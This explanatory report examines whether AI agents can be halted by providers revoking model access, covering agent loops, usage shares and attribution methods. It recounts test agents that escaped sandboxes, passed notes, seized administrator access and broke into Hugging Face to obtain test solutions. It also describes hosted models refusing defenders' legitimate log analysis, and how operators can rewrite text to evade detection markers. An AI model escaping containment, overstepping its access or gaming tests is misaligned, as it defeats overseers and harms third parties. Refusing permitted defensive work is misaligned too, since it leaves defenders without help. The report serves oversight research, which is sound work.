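# Can AI agents be stopped by cutting off their access to hosted models?

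## What stops when an AI agent loses its model?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for its next step and uses tools to carry it out. Depending on the tools, it might answer email, edit files, write software or buy things. The program usually runs on a computer controlled by whoever deployed the agent (the operator), while the model runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The two exchange messages over the internet.

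A company that hosts a model can stop answering an agent's calls, which leaves the agent without a next step. Since only a few companies serve the most capable models, a few refusals could in principle halt many agents at once. That would be useful if agents started doing serious harm, whether a criminal directed them to or a careless operator gave them a bad goal. But nobody designed hosted access for that purpose, and how well it would work depends partly on what stops when an agent loses its model.

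### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming work. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will get: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. It sends the prompt, with a key that identifies the account, through an API, the interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers. The provider runs the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and returns the output. If the output is a final answer, the cycle ends. Otherwise it is a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The program then runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

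"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. In most tool use, the model produces a structured request and the operator's code carries it out. The exceptions are a few tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and a sandbox for executing code. The model can go through several rounds of searching with these tools within a single request from the operator.

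Nearly everything else is on the operator's side too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers, is a useful example because its manual is so detailed. Its memory consists of plain text files in a folder on the operator's disk, and according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview* "there is no hidden state" beyond them. The same machine stores its schedule, in a database, and its login tokens. The provider holds the model and a log of the calls under each account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace a misbehaving agent to its owner, points out that such a log covers little, because the provider sees what goes into the model and what comes out, but not the agent's tools, its surroundings or what it does in the world.

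### A key revoked at 10:20

In a hypothetical case with mechanisms taken from OpenClaw, a small firm runs an agent that wakes every hour, goes through the firm's inbox and buys supplies when they run low. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page describes this kind of timer, which fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each time, the agent reads a short checklist and acts on it.

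At 10:00 the timer fires. The program sends the checklist to the model, which returns a request to open the inbox, and the loop begins. By 10:05 the agent has ordered printer toner from a web shop. At 10:10 it emails a request for forty chairs to a furniture supplier, whose own agent handles incoming mail. At 10:15 it launches a script that will rename and file old invoices for the next hour. At 10:20 the provider revokes the firm's key.

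The revocation has no effect on the firm's computer until the program next calls the model. If the model's last reply, which arrived at 10:19, was an instruction to pay a bill, the program still pays it, then gets an error when it tries to report the payment to the model.

The error is status code 401, "authentication_error", which Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists for a key that is malformed, revoked or expired. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists the same number for the same situation. An overloaded server would have returned a different code (529 at Anthropic, 503 at OpenAI), and programs treat the two differently. Anthropic's client software automatically retries after temporary failures such as dropped connections, rate limits and server faults, twice by default, but not after a key is revoked. OpenClaw tries a spare key only when the provider reports too many requests, according to its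 *Model providers* page. It can switch to a second model if the operator has listed one, but suppose this firm has not.

An agent that loses its model immediately stops doing anything that needs a new decision. It can no longer read mail, draft replies or choose purchases. It also loses any web search that runs on the model provider's servers.

Much of what the agent started continues, though. The shop already has the toner order and can fill it without the agent. The email about the chairs is in the supplier's inbox, and at 10:40 the supplier's agent, which uses its own model under its own account, reads it and accepts the order. The invoice script probably keeps running too, since it is an ordinary program that didn't need the model after launch, but this depends on how the agent started it. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page allows for turns that end with background commands still running, but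 for some scheduled jobs OpenClaw tries to close leftover processes when the job finishes.

Scheduled jobs that don't use the model can keep running after access is cut off. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* page distinguishes jobs that start a round with the model from "command" jobs, which run a script on the operator's machine without calling the model. If the firm has a command job that emails a price list to customers at noon, the email will still go out. OpenClaw lets only the administrator create command jobs, but an agent with free use of the command line could add a similar job to the operating system's own scheduler.

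These leftovers are trivial for an office agent, but they would matter more if the agent had been doing something harmful. A script that copies a customer database to a server abroad can be as simple as one that files invoices, and once the agent has launched it, revoking the key doesn't stop it. Cutting off access prevents the agent from making further decisions, but someone other than the provider has to deal with the consequences of the earlier ones.

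### Dormant, not deleted

At 11:00 the timer fires again. OpenClaw's scheduler runs on the operator's machine, "not inside the model", so it keeps running without the model. The program calls the model, gets the same 401 error, and doesn't try again until noon. Recurring jobs also continue, but after repeated errors OpenClaw spaces out the attempts, from 30 seconds at first to an hour, and returns to the normal schedule after the next success. Restarting the computer does not erase the schedule.

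Suppose that at 13:50 somebody at the firm pastes in a working key. At 14:00 the agent wakes, reads its checklist and memory files, and goes through nearly four hours of mail. The missed work may be marked as due, since OpenClaw updates a checklist task's timestamp only after a run finishes properly. Nobody has to rebuild or retrain anything. The provider deleted nothing, because the parts that make this agent distinct were on the firm's computer, and deleting them would require access to that computer.

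Codex sends the full conversation history with every request, Bolin writes, partly so that each request can stand alone and OpenAI need not store earlier ones. Users can change the address Codex sends requests to, and a different model that receives the history can pick up where the last one left off.

Recovery can be incomplete. OpenClaw disables a one-off job that hits a permanent error, and someone has to switch it back on. The history that Codex keeps includes encrypted notes of the model's reasoning, which only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so an agent that resumed on another company's model would lose them. It would still have the messages, the tool requests and their results, which seems like enough to continue most tasks, perhaps with some repeated work.

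### Which model, and on whose machine

Whether a provider can do any of this depends on what kind of model the agent calls and, separately, on where that model runs. The two are easy to confuse.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini, keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer or licensed cloud companies. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A model is hosted if it runs on another company's servers and local if it runs on hardware that the operator controls.

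In practice, outside operators can use closed models only through a hosted service, while they can also run open-weight models on their own machines. OpenClaw can reach the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through its developer, Moonshot, through Together (an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models for customers) and through several other hosts. It also works with Ollama, vLLM and LM Studio, which are programs for running models on one's own machine. The operator chooses the model with one line in the settings file, such as "anthropic/claude-opus-4-6" for a closed model on Anthropic's servers or "ollama/llama3.3" for an open-weight model on the operator's own machine.

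A company that hosts an open-weight model such as Kimi sees an agent's calls and holds the account, so it can refuse service just as Anthropic can. Chocron and colleagues treat both as one case for tracing purposes. An operator whom Anthropic refuses can legitimately get Claude only from the clouds that Anthropic has licensed. But if Together refuses to serve Kimi, another host may have the identical model, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

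### How wide a cut

Revoking one API key is the narrowest way to cut off an agent's access, and it hardly hinders a determined operator. Customers routinely revoke their own keys. Anthropic's *What should I do if I suspect my API key has been…* advises anyone with a leaked key to delete it and create another on the same page. Anthropic's *Update API Key* describes a request that lets an organisation set a key to inactive and later to active again. To stop an agent, a provider has to close the account, so that every key under it fails and the operator cannot simply make a new one.

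Closing one account doesn't affect other customers, and the operator can still try to open another account or go to a competitor. A provider could instead withdraw a model from everyone, perhaps because it has turned out to be dangerous. The firm in the example would then switch to another of the provider's models by changing a line in its settings. Providers also block whole territories, and OpenAI returns a separate error, 403, for calls from countries it does not support.

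A provider could go further and stop serving all its customers. The firm would then have to move to another company, and so would every other business that relied on the provider, all on the same day. The widest cutoff would require all providers, including inference hosts, to refuse service at once, which no single company can order. Only agents with local models would keep running.

To close only the harmful agent's account, the provider must know which account the agent is using. Shutting down the whole service doesn't require knowing this, but it also stops harmless agents and many applications that aren't agents.

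### An off-switch that nobody designed

OpenClaw has built-in off switches. One setting disables the scheduler and another turns off the hourly waking. Both depend on the operator to use them, so they don't help when the operator is unwilling to stop the agent or is asleep.

Providers use keys and accounts to bill customers, keep thieves out and enforce their terms of use. Refusing access also stops an agent, but only as a side effect of its operator's choice to use a hosted model. Operators have good reasons for that choice. As Chocron and colleagues observe, a hosted model spares them the cost and engineering work of running their own and gives them the strongest models straight away. But these advantages depend on prices and quality, which change. Unlike a machine's emergency stop, which an engineer has to decide to remove, this way of stopping agents could disappear without anyone deciding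 to remove it, if good enough models became cheap enough for operators to run themselves.

Cutting off model access has one advantage over a designed shutdown mechanism, which is that it works from outside the operator's machine. A hostile operator, or an agent that has rewritten its own settings, cannot disable it and can only switch to another model source. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an "inference chokepoint", meaning that each reasoning step of a highly capable agent has to pass through one of a small number of cloud providers. The paper considers this the most reliable place available to detect agents that have escaped human control. The same dependence on a few providers would also make it a place to stop them. The paper finds that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to mixed arrangements and then to fully local ones,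 and outsiders' ability to stop agents would shrink in the same way.

For a provider cut-off to stop an agent, four conditions must hold, and the questions that follow test them against the evidence up to December 2026:

1. The agent depends on the calls. Whatever needs stopping cannot continue without further answers from a hosted model.
2. The provider can identify the agent, or at least the account that pays for its calls.
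3. The provider acts in time, before the harm is done or the agent has left scripts and orders behind it.
4. No replacement is at hand, whether from another provider, an inference host or the operator's own hardware.

The first and fourth conditions are easy to confuse. The firm's noon price list fails the first because it goes out whether or not any model responds. A second provider's key in the settings file would fail the fourth because the agent would still need a model for every decision but could get one from that provider.

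## How many agents depend on a few providers?

A few companies could halt many agents by refusing access to their models only if those agents depend on them. Most well-known commercial agents do. Nobody has counted agents in general, and usage figures from 2026 give very different impressions depending on whether they measure products, text processed or money spent.

### Thirty prominent products

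*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including the underlying model and the ways to stop the agent. They used public information such as manuals, websites and demos, and ran no experiments on the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

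The researchers used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and screened them against three sets of criteria. First, a product had to be an agent, meaning it could work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broad goal, change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions. Second, it had to be prominent, meaning it had at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer was on one of several lists of leading AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum's member list. Third, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills.

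Twelve of the 30 are chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses build their own agents.

Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the agents relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The paper sometimes says "nearly all", which seems a little too strong when five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. Breeze, an agent platform from the business-software company HubSpot, supports only OpenAI models. If HubSpot pays for calls to those models through its own account, as seems likely, OpenAI could halt every Breeze agent by refusing to serve HubSpot.

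Staufer and colleagues see this shared dependence mostly as a weakness, since one company's outage or price rise could hit many products at once. The same dependence makes it easier to stop agents by cutting off model access. That may matter a good deal for four of the 30 products, including Breeze, which have no documented way for the user to stop an agent that is running on its own. But nine of the 30 let users choose between model providers, so losing one provider may not stop them for long.

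### What a list of products misses

The criteria exclude agents for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot for programming. They also exclude toolkits that require software engineering and systems that a company built only for itself. Staufer and colleagues note that systems used inside the leading AI companies are especially opaque. A small developer's agent could be included only if it was popular.

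These exclusions probably make the dependence look greater than it is. A company worth a billion dollars can afford the most expensive models and has customers who expect them. A hobbyist, a small firm or a criminal gang may choose differently. An agent also need not be a product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their own computers, notes that a script of a few dozen lines can be an agent.

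The survey's date also limits what it can show, because the market changed a lot in 2026. OpenClaw, the agent program from the toner example, is missing from the 30 because it became prominent only after the survey closed.

### OpenClaw and the models its users choose

People talk to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Discord or Slack, and it can manage files, browse the web, send email and run commands. The operator chooses which model it uses, whereas HubSpot makes that choice for Breeze.

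OpenClaw comes with connections to more than thirty sources of models. They include the big American labs, most of the well-known Chinese ones, several inference hosts and four programs for running models locally. Adding a second provider later doesn't change the operator's primary model. Some connections have their own default model. For example, an operator who logs in through Google's command-line tool starts with a small Gemini model.

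The best evidence on what users choose comes from OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models through a single API. Its *OpenClaw* page shows nearly the opposite of what the Index found. The page lists the models that OpenClaw users ran most over a month in late 2026, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, came first with 3 trillion tokens, followed by models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, which are also Chinese. The only GPT, Claude or Gemini model in the top ten was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in tenth place with about 1.5% of the top ten's tokens.

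But this sample is skewed. According to OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, the ranking covers only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, and someone who wants only GPT or Claude has little reason to use a reseller. The ranking leaves out people who use OpenClaw through their ChatGPT subscriptions, which OpenAI explicitly allows, and agents whose models run on the operator's own machine. Anthropic's restriction on OpenClaw in April 2026 may also have moved some users away from Claude. So the ranking shows that many OpenClaw agents run without models from the three big American labs, but not what fraction do.

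### Six routes to a model

Who can refuse a call depends on the route it takes. Canale and Soulis list the main routes, and the last column of the table below follows from who runs the servers and who holds the account.

| Route | Examples | Who can refuse the call |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | The provider |
| Cloud resale | Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI | The cloud company, or the model's developer by withdrawing the model from that cloud |
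| Aggregator | OpenRouter | The aggregator, or whichever company runs the model behind it |
| Inference host | Together, Groq, Fireworks | The host, but not the developer of the open-weight model |
| Gateway | Cloudflare AI Gateway, Portkey, LiteLLM | The gateway company, or the company behind the gateway; only the latter if the operator runs the gateway |
| Local runtime | Ollama, LM Studio | Nobody except the operator |

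A gateway is a relay between the agent and the provider. Companies use gateways to track costs or switch between models. The main difference from an aggregator is that a gateway doesn't have to sell the model itself. An operator can run one on their own server with software such as LiteLLM.

An agent's calls can pass through several of these companies. The agent might send a call to a gateway, which forwards it to an aggregator, which buys the answer from an inference host. Any of the three could refuse, but in practice the companies in the middle are easy to replace. If a host refuses, the aggregator can buy the same open-weight model from another host, and if the gateway refuses, the operator can go around it. OpenRouter also has a setting that lets it pick the model for each request, so the operator might not notice that one had become unavailable.

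Changing where an agent reaches its model takes little work, because most agents read the model's address from a single setting, according to Canale and Soulis. Their catalogue of places where software can reach a model has 184 entries. Some of these belong to the same company, so 184 isn't a count of independent suppliers, but it is far more than three.

### Tokens and money in 2026

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes calls from business applications to many labs. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The July figure may be slightly low because Vercel counted only four Chinese labs as open-weight. In August the share reached 56%, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first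 time* (2026).

Spending on the same gateway looked nothing like this. In July open-weight models took 8.6% of the money, and even that was more than double their earlier share. Anthropic alone took 65%, on 30% of the tokens, since an Anthropic token cost on average 4.4 times as much as one from any other lab. In programming, the gateway's largest use by tokens, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the text while Anthropic collected more than four fifths of the money. (Vercel values every request at list price, so discounts could change these figures somewhat.)

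OpenRouter's traffic leans further towards open weights. In June 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that open-weight models accounted for 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six of the nine most-used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. In early December, two American closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, accounted for about 12% of the top ten's tokens in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

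Surveys of businesses still show OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' expenses. Of Ramp's customers that bought AI in July 2026, 6.1% paid for services that run open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Datadog, which monitors software for its customers, found in March that the most common model in their traffic was GPT-4o, an old closed model from OpenAI. But Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) also found no clear winner, with teams increasingly keeping several models in use.

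These results need not conflict, because each company has data only on its own customers. Developers who shop around for cheap tokens tend to use an aggregator or a gateway, while a firm that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud company. Providers sell a lot directly. In late 2025, OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 1 trillion on OpenRouter, according to a16z's *State of AI*. OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion a day, so that ratio may be out of date.

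A lot of open-weight traffic bypasses the aggregators too. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an inference host, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day just from models it has customised for clients, which is more than OpenRouter's entire traffic. Lambert has assembled perhaps the fullest public collection of such figures, but he calls the measurements "incredibly imprecise". He has seen no breakdown between open and closed models from the big cloud companies, which probably serve a lot of both.

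Although 56% of this traffic goes to open-weight models, nearly all of it is hosted, so companies could still refuse to serve it. The rise of open weights changes how many companies would have to refuse. These figures all exclude local use, which no company could cut off. Canale and Soulis point out that a local model generates no external traffic, so a gateway or aggregator has nothing to count.

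### Why the shares disagree

In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and less than 4% of the spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running at least one such model in production. The share of open-weight use on this one gateway therefore depends on whether it is measured by tokens, spending or customers, and none of these measures gives the share of agents that use open-weight models.

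The Index counts products, so a niche business tool counts as much as ChatGPT. Token counts give more weight to agents that read long documents or work around the clock, and spending gives more weight to expensive models. Neither measures how many agents there are.

A model's share of tokens or spending doesn't determine its share of agents. Suppose a hundred office assistants each use a million tokens a day on a closed model, at $5 per million. Another agent sorts documents and uses 900 million tokens a day on an open-weight model, at 10 cents per million. The closed model has 10% of the tokens, 85% of the spending and 99% of the agents. If instead one programming agent used all the closed model's tokens and a hundred small assistants shared the open-weight model's tokens, the token and spending shares would be the same, but the closed model would have 1% of the agents.

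For stopping agents, the figure that matters is how many running agents each company could refuse to serve. Ideally, each agent would also be weighted by the harm it could do, because a thousand agents that sort photographs matter less than one that can break into a bank. Spending on models is a poor measure of that harm, since someone running thousands of simple scams has good reason to use the cheapest model that works. It may be a better guide to how difficult the work is. Vercel argues that customers first decide how good a model a task needs and then look for the lowest price, which would mean that closed models still do most of the work that businesses find hard.

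These shares don't help much when the problem is one particular agent. Stopping it depends on the route it uses to reach a model and how quickly its operator can change that route.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a count of running agents, for the world or for any large country. OpenClaw, for example, is hard to count because it acts through its user's own accounts, so the messages and code it produces look like the user's. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* page, part of a ranking of programming agents, lists the agent's public footprint as "invisible" and warns against taking this as a sign of low usage. Counting is hard even inside one company. When Canale and Soulis tested their detector on a Windows computer, it caught an intermittently running agent in about one scan out of three.

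Without that count, nobody can say what fraction of agents calls a closed model or what fraction runs a model locally. Not knowing the second fraction is the more serious problem for a cut-off, because no provider can cut off agents that run their models locally.

It is also unclear how many agents could carry on with a second model. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, while the smallest mostly used one. The large applications might therefore recover faster than the small ones from losing access to a model, unless they use each model for a different job and have no plan for replacing it.

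Companies that relay or serve the calls could measure more of this than they publish, because tool calls pass through their servers. According to the same report, just under a quarter of requests in May 2026 ended in a tool call, and these requests carried well over half of all tokens. Agents evidently account for a large part of the traffic, but estimating how many there are would require knowing how many requests each one makes.

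## Can a provider tell which agents to stop?

To stop one harmful agent, a provider has to pick it out from all the others it serves. This is harder than refusing service, since providers already have ways to limit and close accounts. In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect a break-in at another company to its own models.

### The powers providers already have

The mildest measure is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens an account can send per minute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the limits Anthropic published in May 2026, which ranged from 50 requests a minute for first-tier accounts to 4,000 for fourth-tier accounts. A lower cap would hardly affect an office agent that runs once an hour, but it would slow one that has to make thousands of decisions an hour.

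For misuse, Anthropic's policy describes throttling an account, then suspending it, and finally terminating it. Providers also retire whole models. When OpenAI retires a model, it gives customers notice by email and a transition period, which suits a planned replacement better than an emergency.

Ansari includes these powers in a catalogue of twenty mechanisms for governing AI while people are using it, rather than during training. Some monitor what a model is doing, some verify that the monitoring is truthful, and the rest intervene. Ansari draws the evidence from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looks more briefly at Amazon's Bedrock. Fifteen of the twenty count as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic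 about the other two.

One of the fifteen mechanisms is an off-switch, which Ansari defines broadly enough to cover throttling, suspending a customer, retiring a model and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It is ready to use against ordinary users and cooperative companies that build on a provider's model. Ansari tests each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, who differ in capability and role. The off-switch is inadequate against two of them: a state that runs models on its own servers, and a highly capable party that retrains the model so that it no longer sets off the safeguards.

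Retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it can't reopen a closed account, and Ansari accepts that suspension by the provider may still work after retraining. The rating is low because it covers the whole mechanism, including the parts that depend on the model's behaviour. The main threats that retraining poses to a cut-off are that the provider may get fewer warning signs and that someone who holds the weights can move the model to other servers.

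Against an ordinary customer, then, the switch works, provided that somebody can say which customer it should apply to.

### Who has which evidence

Suppose an agent starts flooding the furniture supplier from the earlier example with abusive emails, from an address the supplier doesn't recognise. The supplier has the emails and their delivery details, but these don't identify the company whose model wrote the text, let alone the account that paid for it. The provider has the account and a log of its calls, but no particular reason to look at this conversation among all the others running at the same time.

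Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for joining these two sets of evidence. Investigators can already do it for a single incident by following platform records, server logs and payments, with court orders where necessary. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. Techniques for recognising machine-written text don't help much, because at best they show which model produced the text, and many customers share each model.

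### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know for more than a week that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype meant only for internal use on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages.

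OpenAI's technical report describes early signs of trouble. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service with some of the security holes closed and resumed the tests on 7 July.

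The next day agents were on the public internet, and they soon found another unknown flaw in Artifactory that gave them wider access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where the other agents could read them. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's own systems to return credentials. Agents then ran commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

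Fortune (2026) reports that the attack comprised about 17,600 actions, most of which "went nowhere", in Hugging Face's words. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, noticed that the agent had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

The attack depended on OpenAI's models throughout. Agents had left a script on the compromised workers that checked for new commands every five seconds, but those commands came from the agents. If OpenAI had stopped the models, the script would have kept checking and found no new commands. So the first of the four conditions largely held, but nobody knew which models to stop.

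Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents from its systems and disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the model as unknown and leaves open whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

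Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents were attacking those systems too, separately from the Hugging Face break-in, and at first nothing connected the two. Then OpenAI's responders found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, including some Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

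That settled which models were responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that they were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model behind the attack had been unknown until then.

The companies made the connection because an unrelated alert led OpenAI to a file store that the agents had left behind. The case was unusually easy in one respect, because OpenAI was both the operator and the provider and could inspect the agents' machines as well as their model calls. With a customer's agent, it would have had only the calls. But the tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to customers, and OpenAI argues in its report that those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and estimates that the present system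 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Refusing the defenders

While investigating the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They tried hosted models first, but the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face writes, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

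The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also reported by Fortune, 2026), and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. Work that would usually have taken days took hours, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which other defenders can apply to join.

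These refusals blocked single requests and did not close any accounts. An attacker's log looks much the same whether the attacker or the victim sends it to a model, so a provider that closed accounts on the same evidence would make the same mistake with worse consequences. A programme for vetted defenders reduces the problem, but only for those who join before an attack. A provider needs evidence from outside its own logs to tell which account is doing the harm.

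### Shutting down, and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI took days to stop all of its models after it knew they were responsible. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six groups of software containers the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used for messages. The same day, they blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using the research prototype's family of models had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and inference for the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

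OpenAI has since changed its procedure. The system that monitors models' reasoning should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers the page.

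Under this rule, the doubtful run of 27 June would probably have stopped, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to halt it. But the procedure covers OpenAI's own training and testing, and doesn't commit OpenAI to pausing a customer's agent after half an hour of doubt. That promise would be much harder to make, since the customer may be running a business on the agent.

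### Planting a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect an agent with an account without relying on a lucky find. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The agent's program passes what it reads to the model, so the marker ends up in the provider's log, next to the account. The authorised body then tells the providers what to look for and when.

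In the supplier's case, the authority might reply to one of the abusive emails and include a reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent reads the reply at 14:03, the authority asks each participating provider to search its calls from a short period around that time. The provider that finds the number can identify the account and warn the customer, slow the account down or close it. The authority doesn't see anyone else's conversations.

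Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next and plant the marker there. For example, it could put the marker in a file on a server that the agent is likely to search, with a tripwire that records when the agent opens the file. If the authority guesses wrong, it finds nothing, but it also doesn't incriminate anyone.

An exact code works well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code the researchers had put in a conversation or a server's response. Ordinary processing can remove a code before it reaches the model, because some agents summarise web pages or strip out parts of them. Codes in visible text and file names survived filtering better than those in the hidden parts of a page.

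A hostile operator can defeat exact codes by having software rephrase everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style. For conversations, they listed 30 writing patterns. The authority secretly picks five and rewrites its messages to include all of them. The provider runs a classifier over every conversation in the time window and reports a match if it detects at least three of the five. Any one pattern may be common, but few conversations should contain three of the five by chance.

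The researchers tried this on conversations, web pages and hacking. A small open-weight model wrote the conversations, about 200,000 in all. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, the researchers built an agent on another small model and gave it fifteen practice challenges. The table shows the results with five markers, and its last column gives the share of unmarked material that matched by accident.

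| Material | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations are running in the time window, even a 1.5% rate of false matches would produce about 150 of them alongside the marked conversation. Chocron and colleagues intend staff to review the matches, which are no basis for closing accounts automatically. A stricter test, requiring six matches out of nine markers, would cut the false matches to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. A second set of markers in a later exchange should shorten the list further.

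The detection rates may also be somewhat overstated. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

### What the search needs

The computation needed to search for an exact code grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the time window, and the provider can split the work among many machines. In the benchmark, searching the tokenised text that providers already store was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. The benchmark stopped at 13,000 documents, far fewer than a large provider would have to search, but searching for a string of text takes little computation. Searching by meaning takes more because a classifier has to read every session. A provider could reduce this computation by reusing the model's internal activations, if it keeps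 them for long enough.

It matters more whether the provider has a log to search. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers have arranged for it to retain none of their content. For those customers, the provider would have to search almost as the calls came in, or it would find nothing. The authority also has to know fairly precisely when the agent read the marker, and the right provider has to be taking part. If the agent buys its model calls through a reseller, the account in the provider's log may be the reseller's, and the reseller would then have to search its own records too.

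Hugging Face could perhaps have used the method, since the agents were reading data on its servers for days. It would have had to send the request to OpenAI, among others, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The paper assumes that an agent's operator has an account with a vendor, which doesn't quite describe an agent in a company's own laboratory.

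### Operators who rewrite what the agent reads

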